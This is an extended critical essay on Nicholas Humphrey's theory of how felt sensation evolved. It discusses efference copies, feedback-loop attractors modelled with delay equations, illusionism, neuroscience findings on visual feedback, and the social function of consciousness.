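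Monkeys don't always dislike red either. Skalníková and colleagues let four male rhesus monkeys choose between coloured cups with a treat under each, and found no preference for any colour in 1,440 choices. When the monkeys chose from ten colours of sweet bread on a black background, they took the red piece about 31% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The cup result is weak evidence against Humphrey, because the monkeys got a treat whichever cup they chose, and a small red cup differs from a room full of red light. But the bread result does suggest that how monkeys respond to red depends on which object is red.

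The 1972 result supports Humphrey best, because the monkeys' displeasure lasted after they had lost interest in what they were looking at. This suggests that monkeys evaluate light itself, though not that the evaluation was ever a bodily movement.

The history of colour vision makes that harder to believe for red. Most mammals can't tell red from green. Skalníková and colleagues date the gene duplication that gave Old World monkeys this ability to about 40 million years ago, long after Humphrey thinks sensations became private. So the difference a monkey feels between red and green can't have descended unbroken from an ancient wriggle. Humphrey would now answer that selection went on reshaping sensations inside the brain. But if a sensation can get its character without ever having been a movement, the ancient wriggles explain less than they seemed to.

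### Why read the response instead of the signal?

The animal in Humphrey's story learns about red light by monitoring its own command for a bodily response, rather than the signal from its skin. Humphrey argues that a fresh analysis of the signal would "miss a trick", because the command already encodes where the stimulus is, what kind it is and what to do about it.

How much a copy of an animal's commands can reveal about a stimulus depends on how many responses the animal has. Suppose it meets ten kinds of chemical and can only accept or reject them. A copy of its commands can distinguish two cases, which is at most one bit of information. A sense organ that distinguished all ten would supply log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A command based on a signal can never contain more information about the stimulus than the signal did, and usually contains much less.

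So Humphrey's theory requires almost as many responses as there are sensations, and he imagines separate wriggles for salt, sugar, red and blue. People can tell apart perhaps a million colours. Three muscles that could each contract to a hundred different degrees could in principle produce a million wriggles, but it is hard to see what use an animal would have for them.

The command does have the advantage of reflecting the animal's state as well as the stimulus. Rats that are short of salt will drink brine that they would normally refuse as too strong, and a copy of the command to drink would show that salt is good for them now. If sensations are meant to tell an animal how things are going for it, the command is a sensible place to look. Using the command may have been an easy way to begin, but it doesn't look like the only way, because a brain could also combine the taste with the body's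 need for salt directly, without involving movement. And on Humphrey's own account, animals soon developed a second channel that does analyse the signal afresh, for perception.

### Looking for traces in living animals

Motor commands reach sensory areas in present-day brains. The physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt introduced the term "efference copy" in 1950 to explain how an animal distinguishes its own movements from movements in the world. When you move your eyes, the image on your retina moves but the room seems to stay still, partly because your brain allows for the command it has just given. In a singing cricket, a nerve cell carries a copy of the song command to the hearing system and damps its response, so the cricket doesn't deafen itself.

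These copies help the animal discount stimulation that it has caused, whereas Humphrey's copy would have to carry information about stimulation from outside.

The inner ear offers a closer parallel. The brain sends nerve fibres to the ear and, in fish, to the organs along the body that detect movement in the water. The cells these fibres come from develop alongside the motor neurons of the face and probably evolved from them. So some commands that once went to muscles seem to have switched to sense organs, which is roughly what privatisation requires. But these commands mostly adjust the organ's sensitivity, and there is no sign that they produce sensations.

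Better evidence would be activity in a sensory area that resembles a command and differs between red and blue while the animal keeps still. Losing that activity would also have to remove the felt quality of colour. Humphrey cites no recording of such activity in either paper.

He doesn't match his later stages to living animals either. The sea urchin and the leech can serve as examples of the first two, and many animals have efference copies, though none are known to work in reverse. The most important case is the frog, which doesn't squirm when red light falls on its back. On Humphrey's theory, its ancestors must have either privatised that response or lost it. If they privatised it, frogs have the loop and lack only whatever makes it feel like something, but if they lost it, the loop may have evolved much later. The two possibilities imply different things about a frog's brain, which an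 anatomist could look for.

### The commentaries and the charge of a just-so story

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wrote the fiercest of the ten commentaries, *Correlation vs. Causality* (2000). He calls Humphrey's account a just-so story, after Rudyard Kipling's tales such as how the leopard got its spots. He asks why each step should involve any feeling. An animal needs to pull away from harmful things, he argues, but it can do that without an "ow". He accuses Humphrey of assuming the feeling by using a word that implies it. He also calls efference a red herring, because lifting your finger on purpose feels like something, and that feeling needs explaining too. Harnad says he could easily build a loop that fitted Humphrey's description, and asks whether it would also be conscious.

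Humphrey answers that this position makes no predictions and cannot be tested. If someone built the right circuits into a machine, Harnad would refuse in advance to count anything it did as evidence. Humphrey compares him to the churchmen who told Darwin that God had made living things look as if they had evolved. Harnad replies that he will bring feelings into the explanation as soon as there is something that only they can do.

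Harnad's general complaint applies to any theory that explains feeling by what the brain does, so it doesn't count against this sequence in particular. His point about the "ow" does count against it, because in the 2000 paper the animal needs to represent stimulation "and how it feels about it" well before Humphrey has explained what feeling is. The 2025 paper is more careful and states that the early copies have no phenomenal quality.

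Robert Van Gulick made a milder version of the objection. He imagined a robot that responds to stimuli and monitors its responses, and saw little reason to think it would be conscious. Humphrey agrees that it is fair to ask whether he has picked the right features. But he adds that his model describes a history and is not a blueprint, and that nobody could build the details without retracing much of that history.

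Van Gulick and Valerie Hardcastle also doubted that seeing is a response at the body's surface. When Van Gulick looks at a red Coke can, the redness seems to be on the can. Humphrey tells him to walk up to it until he sees only a red blur. Humphrey argues that the experience must concern the image at Van Gulick's eyes, because the experience has changed and the can hasn't. But this shows only that what you see depends on where your eyes are. A camera's picture also changes as the camera approaches a can, even though the camera isn't responding to anything at its lens.

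Humphrey conceded a point to two other commentators, Ralph Ellis and Natika Newton. He had written that sensations feel like something and that ordinary actions, such as waving, hardly do. They objected that acting always feels like something, and he agreed that he had been at least partly wrong. He used their point to answer a challenge from John Searle about the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two positions. The experience changes although the image on the eye stays the same. Humphrey suggested that the viewer's plan for reaching out to the cube changes, and that the plan has a slight feel of its own. If that feel comes from imagining how the reach would feel, he can keep his claim that all experience is sensory. But this answer adds a new kind of experience, and he admits that it makes the story considerably more complicated.

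Andy Clark proposed that you can tell whether you are seeing or hearing because the two ways of gathering information are different enough. Humphrey thinks you can tell only from the sensation, and he has some evidence. Once his monkey Helen had learned to reach for a flashing light on a stick, she also reached for a clicking loudspeaker on a stick, and he had trouble teaching her to respond to the light and ignore the sound. When he put the light and the loudspeaker close together, she sometimes reached between them. A person who had lost conscious touch in one arm could point to where something had touched it, but sometimes said he had smelt it and sometimes that he had heard it. These cases fit Humphrey's view that when a sensation is lost, its style is lost with it. But Helen may just have learned that things on sticks were worth reaching for.

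Clark also asked a harder question about Humphrey's claim that a sensation feels as it does because you are the author of it. He asked why knowing that you are the author should feel like anything, any more than knowing that Paris is the capital of France does. Humphrey replied that to feel something just is to be the author of a certain kind of response, and that knowledge has nothing to do with it. But plants and thermostats also produce responses, so he needs to say which kind of response has an author. He conceded to Van Gulick that there was "a big I.O.U. outstanding" on this point, thought that the mathematics of dynamical systems might help, and expected someone else to do the work.

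In 2025 Humphrey offered the sequence as a proof of principle that a materialist explanation of feeling is possible. This is a smaller claim than saying the sequence happened, and it is less vulnerable to the charge of being a just-so story, because a proof of principle needs only steps that could have occurred, the last of which must end in feeling. By then he had taken up the mathematics himself, and he now relies mostly on the patterns that form in the loop.

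## Feedback loops and the feel of experience

Humphrey thinks activity looping between the brain's commands and its map of the body turned a plain record of red light into an experience of redness.

### What a delay does to a loop

A signal takes time to travel round a feedback loop, so the activity at any moment depends partly on the activity a little earlier. A shower with a long pipe has a similar delay. The temperature of the water depends on where the tap was set several seconds ago, so if you keep adjusting the tap without waiting, the water gets too hot and then too cold.

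Mathematicians describe such systems with delay differential equations. An ordinary differential equation gives the rate at which something changes from its present state alone. A delay differential equation also uses its state at some earlier time. If x is the amount of activity in the loop, a simple example is:

dx/dt = −x(t) + f(x(t − τ))

The left side is the rate at which activity changes at time t. On the right, −x(t) makes the activity fade, and f(x(t − τ)) adds the signal that returns through the loop. The delay τ is the time a signal takes to go round the loop, and f determines how much comes back for a given amount sent out.

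You can predict how a pendulum will swing from two numbers, its position and its speed. To predict the loop, you need to know its activity at every moment of the last delay, because all of that activity is still on its way round. Even a short delay contains infinitely many moments, so the loop's state has infinitely many dimensions. Vas (2011) explains in *Periodic Orbits and Global Dynamics for Delay Differential Equations* that you have to start from a whole function instead of a single value. Scholarpedia's *Mackey-Glass equation* describes a well-known delay equation for blood cell production as infinite-dimensional for the same reason.

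Humphrey concludes from this kind of mathematics that activity in a feedback loop can outlast whatever started it. He thinks this gives sensations their "thick moment", the impression that the present has some depth. The activity can also settle into an attractor, a pattern that then sustains itself. Small changes to the wiring can alter the attractor's shape dramatically, so there are many possible sensations for natural selection to act on. Feedback also either takes hold or doesn't, which he compares on The Jim Rutt Show to the howl that starts when you move a microphone too close to a loudspeaker.

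He also says there that he was looking for something in the brain with "the potential for mystery", and that these attractors could have infinitely many dimensions. That is less mysterious than it sounds. A guitar string has infinitely many dimensions too, because to describe its shape you must give the position of every point along it. And even if a system's state has infinitely many dimensions, its attractors may have only a few. Farmer, in *Chaotic Attractors of an Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical System*, computed attractors for the blood-cell equation and found that their dimension rose from about 2 to about 20 as he lengthened the delay. (Humphrey thinks the faster nerves of warm-blooded animals helped the loops along, but faster nerves shorten the delay, which in Farmer's example makes the attractors simpler.)

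The blood-cell equation behaves in complicated ways because its f has a hump, so a large amount of activity brings back less than a moderate amount. Vas reports that when more activity always brings back more, most starting states lead to a steady level. Krisztin's *Global Dynamics of Delay Differential Equations* describes one such case, in which the possible long-run behaviour forms a solid three-dimensional spindle. The spindle has a steady state at each tip, an unstable one in the middle and a single repeating cycle round the waist. Almost every state that starts inside the spindle ends up at one of the tips.

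Humphrey wants his feedback loop to switch on sharply and also to hold rich patterns. The simplest feedback that produces a sharp switch doesn't produce rich patterns. A more complicated loop might do both, but he doesn't propose an equation for one.

### Two small loops

Whether a loop switches on sharply depends on f, as two examples show. In both, the gain g sets how strongly the loop feeds activity back, and the delay is one unit of time.

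The first loop is:

dx/dt = −x + g·tanh(x delayed)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply through zero and levels off at 1. Vas notes that this equation models the voltage of a single nerve cell that excites itself. The activity holds steady when the amount that fades equals the amount that comes back, so x = g·tanh(x). For small x, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the loop returns about g times what it receives. If g is below 1, the activity dies out. If g is above 1, even a trace of activity grows until the curve levels off. At g = 1.5 it settles near 1.29, because tanh(1.29) is about 0.86 and 1.5 × 0.86 is about 1.29.

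The second loop is:

dx/dt = −x + g·x²/(1 + x²)

The x in the fraction is again the delayed one. Squaring makes weak activity come back much weaker still, roughly as if a nerve cell ignored its inputs until several arrived together. Setting what fades equal to what comes back and dividing by x gives x² − gx + 1 = 0, so:

x = (g ± √(g² − 4))/2

The square root has no real value when g is below 2, so the loop can't sustain activity. At g = 2 a sustained state appears at x = 1. At g = 2.01 there are two solutions, about 1.1 and 0.9. The higher one is a stable level of activity and the lower one is a threshold. A stimulus that pushes activity above 0.9 and keeps it there for the length of the delay will switch the loop on, while the activity from a weaker stimulus will fade away.

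| Gain g | Where the first loop settles | Where the second loop settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.29 | 0 |
| 1.99 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 2.01 | 1.93 | 1.1, if a stimulus lifts it above 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 2.46 | 2.0, if a stimulus lifts it above 0.5 |

So a loop can have feedback without switching on suddenly. As the gain rises, activity in the first loop grows smoothly from zero, while activity in the second jumps. Humphrey's microphone is an example of a loop that switches on suddenly, but he would have to show that the loop in the brain does too.

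The second loop also has a fault as a model of sensation. Once it is on, it stays on, whereas you stop seeing red soon after the red light goes out. A gain slightly below 2 works better. Suppose the gain, g, is 1.8 and a stimulus adds a steady amount to the activity. As the stimulus strengthens, the activity rises gradually to about 0.35, then jumps to about 1.3 when the stimulus passes 0.15. If the stimulus then weakens, the activity stays high until the stimulus falls below about 0.09, when the activity drops sharply. This loop still switches on and off abruptly, but it needs the light to stay on.

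### How sudden was the beginning?

Humphrey bases his estimate of a few hundred generations on the idea that such attractors are all-or-nothing. On The Jim Rutt Show, he admits that such an abrupt start is in a sense thoroughly anti-Darwinian, since Darwin expected mental powers to emerge gradually, but says that language seems to have appeared in much the same way.

Dennett thought that sentience comes in degrees, and he distrusted sharp beginnings in evolution generally. He liked to point out that every mammal had a mammal as its mother, yet there have not always been mammals. We can resolve this puzzle by giving up the idea of a first mammal, and he thought we should give up the idea of a first conscious animal too.

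The second loop gives Humphrey a good answer. The gain could rise slowly over the generations, with every animal closely resembling its mother, and a sustained state would still appear at a definite value. Suppose the gain varies within a population with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the average rises by 0.0005 each generation. When the average is 1.9, about 2% of the animals have a gain above 2. After 400 generations the average reaches 2.1, and about 98% have a gain above 2. With these numbers, Humphrey's few hundred generations is about right. If the average rose ten times more slowly, the change would take 4,000 generations, which is still very quick by geological standards.

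But even in this loop the boundary is less sharp than it looks. When the gain is just short of 2, activity dies out very slowly, because what comes back almost makes up for what fades. Without feedback, activity takes about 1.1 units of time to fall from 1.5 to 0.5. With a gain of 1.9 it takes about 26 units, and with a gain of 1.99 about 110. If one unit were a twentieth of a second, activity in an animal with a gain of 1.99 would linger for more than five seconds, even though its loop had no sustained state. An animal with a gain of 2.01 would have a sustained state, but a dip from 1.1 to 0.9 would be enough to end it.

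These two animals would differ very little. If a sensation feels like something because the activity is drawn out, feeling would come by degrees, as Dennett thought. If the attractor is the reason, there could be a first animal that felt. Humphrey attributes both the thick moment and the attractor to feedback, but he doesn't say which one an animal needs to feel anything.

A switch is also compatible with the degrees of sentience that Humphrey now allows among sentient animals. In the second loop, the sustained level starts at 1 and rises to 2 as the gain increases from 2 to 2.5, so two animals' loops could both be on while one was much more active than the other. He now disagrees with Dennett only about the bottom of the scale.

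None of this gives a date. A gain could pass a critical value in a fish as easily as in an early mammal.

### A text about a white whale

Even if the brain does contain such an attractor, Humphrey doesn't think anything in it is red or painful. He distinguishes the brain activity that carries information from the idea the brain forms by interpreting it, and compares the two to the printed text of *Moby Dick* and the story a reader gets from it. Just as the ink isn't white or whale-like, nothing in the brain has to be red for someone to experience red.

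This is why he distrusts the search for a neural correlate of consciousness, if that means looking for brain activity whose physical properties match the properties of experience. He makes this complaint about integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a certain structure of causes and effects in the brain. Closer to Truth's *Humphrey's Mental Representations and Brain Attractors*, a summary that Humphrey checked in 2024, describes a "sensory text" and then a "conscious reading" of it, with felt qualities arising only in the reading.

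The text still has to be of a special kind, and Humphrey explains why with an object made by the psychologist Richard Gregory. The object is based on the impossible triangle, a drawing in which three straight bars seem to join at right angles in a way no solid object could. Gregory's wooden version looks like the drawing from exactly one position. From anywhere else, it is visibly an odd shape with a gap in it. Humphrey suggested calling it the Gregundrum, from "Gregory" and "conundrum".

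Humphrey thinks the brain makes something similar to Gregory's object for itself. He calls it the ipsundrum, from the Latin *ipse*, "self". It is the special attractor that the subject reads as a sensation with an inexplicable quality. Someone studying the brain from outside would see only nerve cells exciting one another, much as someone standing to one side of Gregory's object sees only wood.

Humphrey criticises other theorists for expecting brain activity to resemble experience, yet he seems to have picked attractors because they are strange and drawn out, as experience is. A text about infinity doesn't have to be infinitely long, so it is unclear why a representation of something mysterious would need a mysterious vehicle. He could use the Gregundrum to answer this. It isn't an impossible object, but its exact shape matters, because most pieces of wood don't look impossible from any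 angle. Similarly, perhaps only certain attractors are suited to being read as redness. That answer is reasonable, but he hasn't said which features would make an attractor suitable. Until he does, we can't use the number of an attractor's dimensions to judge whether an animal feels.

### Illusion or surrealism

If the ipsundrum is like Gregory's triangle, it seems to follow that the felt quality of experience is an illusion. Humphrey used to say so, and Dennett took up the idea enthusiastically. This view, now known as illusionism, holds that experiences only seem to have felt qualities, and that the task is to explain why they seem to.

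Humphrey changed his mind about the label in *Redder than Red* (2016), where he proposed "surrealism" instead. He argued that sensations can't be illusory insofar as they represent how we feel about a stimulus, which is real. Picasso said his sculpture of a goat was more like a goat than a real goat, and Humphrey thinks the red we experience is redder than real red in the same way. He also thought calling consciousness an illusion was "bad politics", because people take it to mean that consciousness doesn't exist.

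The philosopher Keith Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, replied that this could mean two things. On one reading, which he called illusionism, sensations represent our real responses to stimuli but misrepresent them as simple, inner feels. He pointed out that an illusion need not be a fault. Just as sociological reports about parents and children wouldn't move anyone as *King Lear* does, he argued, a representation of millions of nerve signals wouldn't have the impact of pain. On the other reading, representing a feel brings it into existence as a distinct property, which would make Humphrey a realist. Frankish found passages supporting each reading but suspected that Humphrey was "still an illusionist at heart". Marcinčinová (2024), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention*, also treats surrealism as a form of illusionism, in which the illusion has a useful function.

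In the 2025 paper Humphrey insists again that the representation is no illusion, because the subject is "not being misinformed about what is happening". He says the brain uses a spare dimension to add a commentary to information that is still accurate. Frankish could accept this too, but he would ask whether what the commentary adds is true.

Humphrey's best argument for realism is that it makes no sense to experience a feel that doesn't exist, so if you seem to feel pain, you feel pain. But François Kammerer, whose work Frankish discusses, suggests that this seems so obvious because we are born with a rough theory of our own minds, according to which a false experience affects us just as a true one does. If we apply that theory to experience itself, a false experience of pain must affect us exactly as pain does, and so it would be pain. The idea of an illusory pain would then seem absurd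 to us whether or not illusionism was true.

The choice between the two readings makes little difference to deciding which animals feel. On either reading, an animal feels only if its brain represents its own responses in the special way, so an illusionist and a surrealist would look for the same thing in a frog. The realist reading leaves more to explain, because it requires a representation to create the property it represents, and a novel about whales, for example, can't create whales.

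### Who reads the text?

Humphrey proposes that a "proto-self" monitors the response and reads it like a text. This proto-self has to be some unfeeling part of the brain that uses information about the body. If it already had feelings, the theory would assume what it is meant to explain. It also can't be the sense of being someone, because he thinks sensations create that later.

On Humphrey's account, a frog has something of this sort, the central processor of its global workspace. So the frog must lack the right loop, or its processor must be unable to read the loop in the right way. If it lacks only the loop, then the only difference between a frog and a dog in their capacity to feel is a pattern of activity that nobody has described precisely enough to look for.

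Someone who has never heard of whales can learn about them from *Moby Dick* because the book is written in words the reader already knows. It is harder to see how the first animal with an ipsundrum could read it as redness, since no animal had ever had a concept of such a quality. The philosopher Katalin Balog raises this kind of objection against illusionists, arguing that if nothing has felt qualities, it would be a miracle for us to have concepts of them. Frankish concedes that explaining where these concepts get their content is a major challenge. He suggests that these concepts look simple but have hidden parts, and gives the example of people with pain asymbolia, who recognise their pains but don't mind them, perhaps because they have lost one part of the ordinary concept and kept the rest.

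Humphrey's talk of riddles also raises a problem about animals. If a sensation has its felt quality because the subject finds it unaccountable, then a mouse would have to find something unaccountable, and mice don't seem to wonder about such things. Pete Mandik, another philosopher Frankish answers, observes that even among humans, hardly anyone outside philosophy departments thinks their experiences are anomalous. Frankish replies that people do come to think so after a little prompting, but this doesn't help with mice, which can't be prompted. Humphrey told The Jim Rutt Show that he has to do some "clever footwork" here, because making us feel that we are beyond scientific explanation can't have been the original function of consciousness. He would do better to say that a mouse only has to represent its state as painful, and that the puzzlement came later, with humans.

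The comparison with a text doesn't explain why any of this reading is felt. Brains interpret things all the time without feeling. When you see that a door is shut, your brain has interpreted a pattern of light, and Humphrey himself says this has hardly any quality. He would answer that in this case the brain represents a door, while in sensation it represents how you are being affected. But his own theory includes animals that represent how they are being affected and feel nothing, because the efference copy did this before the loop existed. So the content "this is happening to me, and it is bad" is not enough, and something about the loop has to make the badness felt.

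An illusionist can stop there and say that feeling is nothing more than being represented as felt. Harnad found that answer unsatisfying in the earlier version of the theory, which appealed to wriggles, and anyone who shares his objection will find the appeal to attractors no more satisfying.

### Looking for the loop in the brain

Humphrey admits that nobody has yet seen these attractor states in a living brain. But neuroscientists have found a good deal of evidence that conscious vision involves some kind of feedback. When an image appears, signals travel from the primary visual cortex, V1, to higher areas within about a tenth of a second, and the higher areas then send signals back.

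In 2001 Hans Supèr, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme recorded from V1 in monkeys that had to find a patch of texture on a textured background. The first burst of activity was the same whether or not the monkey noticed the patch. A later increase, which the researchers attributed to signals from higher areas, was missing when the monkey didn't notice the patch. In the same year Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh used magnetic pulses to stimulate V5, an area that processes motion, and this made people see moving flashes. When they applied a weaker pulse to V1 a few hundredths of a second later, people often saw no flash, or one that didn't move. This suggested that V5 had to send signals back to V1 before people could see the moving flash.

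These results would help explain blindsight, since a patient without V1 has lost one end of the loop. But a loop through V1 may not be essential. Juha Silvanto and colleagues (2007) made the blindsight patient GY see flashes in his blind field by stimulating V5 on both sides of his brain at once. He still has V1 on one side, so the flashes might have depended on that. Feedback also has uses that don't obviously involve feeling. Lisa Kirchberger and colleagues (2021) switched off V1 in mice shortly after an image appeared, once the first signals had passed through. The mice got worse at picking out a textured figure from its background, which in Humphrey's terms is a failure of perception.

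Experiments have also found evidence of sudden switching. Andreas Kleinschmidt and colleagues (2002) slowly raised and lowered the contrast of letters. As the contrast fell, people kept seeing a letter at levels too low for them to have noticed it while the contrast was rising. The second loop behaves similarly with a gain of 1.8. Bram van Vugt and colleagues (2018) showed monkeys very faint spots of light. Spots that a monkey reported set off strong, lasting activity in the frontal cortex, while the signals from many that it missed faded before getting there. However, researchers usually take such "ignition" as support for the global workspace, which Humphrey thinks can operate without any feeling. The clearest switch found so far therefore seems to belong to the kind of consciousness, without feeling, that he grants to frogs.

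The largest recent study also complicates that picture. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested predictions of global workspace theory and integrated information theory on 256 people, recording brain activity in three ways. Visual areas at the back of the brain stayed active for about as long as an image remained on the screen. But the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony between those areas that integrated information theory predicted, and mostly didn't find the second burst of frontal activity that workspace theory predicted for the moment the image disappeared. Humphrey's theory wasn't among those tested. The sustained visual activity could come from a feedback loop that needs a stimulus to keep it going, but it could also come from an area that simply responds to what is in front of the eyes.

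All these loops run between sensory areas, or between sensory areas and the frontal cortex. Humphrey's loop runs between a command for a bodily response and the map of the place where the stimulus arrived. Signals about movement do reach the visual cortex in mice. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) found that much of the activity there, even in darkness, correlates with running and facial movements. But Bharath Talluri and colleagues (2023) found very little such activity in monkeys after accounting for changes in what the eyes were seeing. Humphrey counts both mice and monkeys as sentient. And the mouse signals accompany real movements, whereas his loop is supposed to work when the animal keeps still.

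Having attractors in the brain doesn't set mammals and birds apart from other animals. A fruit fly's brain contains a ring of nerve cells in which one patch of activity marks the direction the fly is facing. The patch moves round as the fly turns and persists in the dark. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues showed that it behaves as an attractor, but Humphrey doesn't think insects feel anything. Amit Vinograd and colleagues (2024) found another attractor in the hypothalamus of male mice, where activity connected with aggression builds up and then lasts. When the researchers briefly stimulated the right cells, the activity shifted to a new level and stayed there for a while. This is closer to what Humphrey needs, because it seems to track the animal's own state, but fish and frogs also have a hypothalamus, so having one doesn't distinguish mammals and birds either.

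Frogs have a feedback loop in their visual system. Their optic tectum sends signals to a small nearby structure called the nucleus isthmi, which sends signals back. Frogs with a damaged nucleus isthmi ignore prey in part of their visual field. If feedback were enough for feeling, this loop would make frogs a candidate for it. Humphrey has to say that it is the wrong kind of loop, but at present he has no measurement that would distinguish it from the right kind.

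## What phenomenal experience is for

Even if someone found the right kind of loop in a mouse's brain and none in a frog's, Humphrey would still have to explain why natural selection favoured the loop. He calls his evolutionary account "seriously incomplete" until he can say what the felt quality of sensations does for an animal.

### Fodor's challenge

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone could say what consciousness is for. In his London Review of Books piece on *Radiant Cool* (2004), a philosophical detective novel by Dan Lloyd, he wrote that consciousness seems to be "among the chronically unemployed". He argued that, since Freud, it has become clear that very complicated mental processes can be unconscious. Nobody, he said, could name a process that can happen only because the mind is conscious. As far as anyone knew, our minds could do everything they do just as well without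 consciousness. In a letter responding to the piece, Daniel Dennett compared Fodor to the Iraqi information minister who had cheerfully denied reality on television during the invasion, but he didn't name anything that consciousness does.

Anyone who thinks that feeling is an adaptation has to answer Fodor's objection. If a mouse that felt pain behaved exactly like one that didn't, selection couldn't favour the feeling. In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) apply this reasoning to "zombies", philosophers' imaginary creatures that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. If feeling has a function that nothing else performs, a creature without it would fail at something and so couldn't behave exactly as we do.

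But Fodor's challenge is less damaging than it sounds, because even if an unfelt process could do whatever feeling does, feeling might still be how some animals do it. Feathers help birds to fly, even though bats fly without them. The biologist Thurston Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, says that a full answer would have to identify something that consciousness does better than all possible non-conscious alternatives, and he thinks this may be beyond us for now. That standard is too strict, since feeling only had to do better than the alternatives available to evolution at the time.

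When Humphrey quotes Fodor in the Royal Society paper, he inserts "phenomenal" before "consciousness", though Fodor was writing about consciousness in general. Humphrey thinks cognitive consciousness has an obvious use, so he only has to explain what the felt quality is for. This is the harder question, because he has already accepted that animals he thinks feel nothing can plan and choose.

### A self that matters

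Humphrey thinks blindsight patients such as DB disown their correct guesses because no sensation comes with them. He reasons that if all our senses were like this, so that we had "blind-touch, blind-hearing, blind-everything", we would have no sense of self left. He calls the self that sensations build the phenomenal self, and he thinks an animal that has one matters to itself in a new and deeper way.

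Humphrey finds support in David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that whenever he looked for himself he found only some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love, hatred or pain. Hume thought he could truly be said not to exist during sound sleep, when he had no perceptions. Humphrey takes "perception" here to mean sensation, but Hume's list includes love and hatred, which don't come from any sense organ. Sound sleep also stops both thought and feeling, so it can't show which of them the self depends on.

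The patient TN is harder for Humphrey to explain, because he talks freely about what he sees while denying any visual sensations. If missing sensations made people disown their sight, TN should disown his at least as firmly as DB did. Humphrey suggests that in other patients, normal sight on one side masks what they are aware of. He may be right, but this masking would also explain why DB was so surprised by his own guesses. DB wouldn't have noticed the information he was using, whether or not sensations give people a self.

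DB had also lost only part of one sense, and he was still someone who could be surprised. People born blind or deaf have a full sense of self. Nobody has described a patient who lost felt sensation in every sense and could still report what had happened to the self, so Humphrey has to extrapolate from a gap in vision to the loss of all felt sensation.

It is also unclear how mattering to itself would help an animal survive. A frog in a snake's mouth struggles hard to get out, on Humphrey's account without feeling that its life matters. A phenomenal self would have to give an animal some further advantage, and Humphrey thinks much of that advantage came from dealing with other animals.

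### Fossey's gorillas

Humphrey's interest in social life goes back to a visit to Dian Fossey, who studied mountain gorillas in Rwanda. He had met her at Cambridge while she was writing up her doctorate, and she invited him to her camp. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he spent three months there. The Royal Society paid for the trip so that he could measure the skulls of gorillas that poachers had killed, and he spent the first weeks boiling carcasses and stripping the flesh from the bones.

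The gorilla skulls were enormous, and the brains inside them had been smaller than a human's but much bigger than a monkey's. When Humphrey went into the forest to watch living gorillas, he couldn't see what they needed such brains for. They had plenty of food and hardly any enemies except people, and they seemed to do little but lie in the sun and chew. Then he asked himself what he would be thinking about in their place, and realized he had been thinking about his friends and girlfriends in Cambridge and the problems they were causing him. When he looked at the gorillas again, he noticed constant squabbles over rank, food and mates. He decided that they had to be "natural psychologists" to live together.

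In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) describes another discovery, which he made at Cambridge. He had been pitying some laboratory monkeys because their cages were bare. Then he saw an infant pestering its mother and two adolescents having a mock fight, and realised that the monkeys had each other to explore.

The paper starts with the puzzle of why apes can reason impressively in laboratories when they seem hardly ever to reason that way about practical problems in the wild. Animals don't usually have abilities far beyond their needs. Even chimpanzees that fish for termites with a stick appear to have learned how by trial and error or by copying. A researcher who tried termite fishing himself concluded that he couldn't have predicted which kind of probe would work best.

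Humphrey proposed that apes need their intelligence to deal with one another. As in chess, each move an ape makes provokes a reply, so it has to think several moves ahead. Its opponents belong to its own breeding community, so if cunning apes have more offspring, each generation will face more cunning opponents than the last. Humphrey called this a ratchet. An animal that spends all morning socialising must be at least twice as productive in the afternoon, so he expected complex societies to evolve only where better techniques bring in much more food.

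On The Jim Rutt Show, Humphrey says that nobody had connected social life and intelligence before. But in the postscript to his 1976 paper, he acknowledges that Alison Jolly had anticipated several of his points ten years earlier in a paper on lemurs.

### The society of selves

The 1976 paper is about intellect and doesn't claim that intelligent animals need felt experience. Humphrey connected the two by asking how a gorilla could predict what other gorillas will do. Working out another ape's behaviour from scratch would be extremely difficult, but imagining yourself in its place is much easier. For example, a young gorilla might want food that lies beside a bigger male. He imagines being the bigger male, realises he would be angry if another gorilla took the food, and waits. On Humphrey's account, he can do this because he knows from his own experience what anger is like.

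Humphrey calls the result "the society of selves", in which each animal recognises that others have selves too and can model what they feel. He describes phenomenal consciousness as "our ticket" to this society.

This explains why it helps to imagine yourself in someone else's place, but not why the imagined anger has to feel like anything. The young gorilla's brain could run its anger circuits on the other male's situation and use the result to predict an attack without feeling anything. Humphrey accepts something close to this. He told The Jim Rutt Show that artificial intelligence might understand other minds by another route, but that this is "not the way nature did it". That is a fair reply to Fodor, because feeling could have evolved for this purpose even if something else could serve it, just as feathers help birds fly even though bats fly without them. But Humphrey then needs evidence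 that animals did come to understand other minds through feeling.

### Effects, selection and social life

Humphrey claims that felt experience has effects, that selection favoured it because of those effects, and that the important effects were social. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone could accept the first and reject the other two. For example, the sound of a heartbeat helps doctors diagnose illness, but hearts didn't evolve to make that sound.

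People talk about their experiences, which is the most familiar evidence that experience has effects. If you say that a pain is getting worse, the pain, or at least the brain activity responsible for it, has presumably helped make you say so. Fitch and colleagues also point out that disturbances of consciousness, such as schizophrenia, clearly disturb behaviour. This is weaker evidence, since one fault in the brain could cause both disturbances.

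A feeling that accompanies a response may not cause it. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, LeDoux (2025) discusses rats that freeze when they are in danger while their blood pressure rises. He argues that separate circuits, working in parallel, control these responses and produce the feeling of fear, so a rat might be afraid without its fear making it freeze. LeDoux doesn't rule out that consciousness controls some behaviour, but he concludes that researchers need to choose behaviour that depends on it.

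To show that selection favoured feeling, Humphrey needs evidence about its history as well as its present effects. Fitch and colleagues compare feeling with feathers, which dinosaurs had before any of them could fly. Selection later adapted birds' wing feathers for flight, for example by making them asymmetrical. Ostriches no longer fly but still have feathers, which may now help with display or temperature control.

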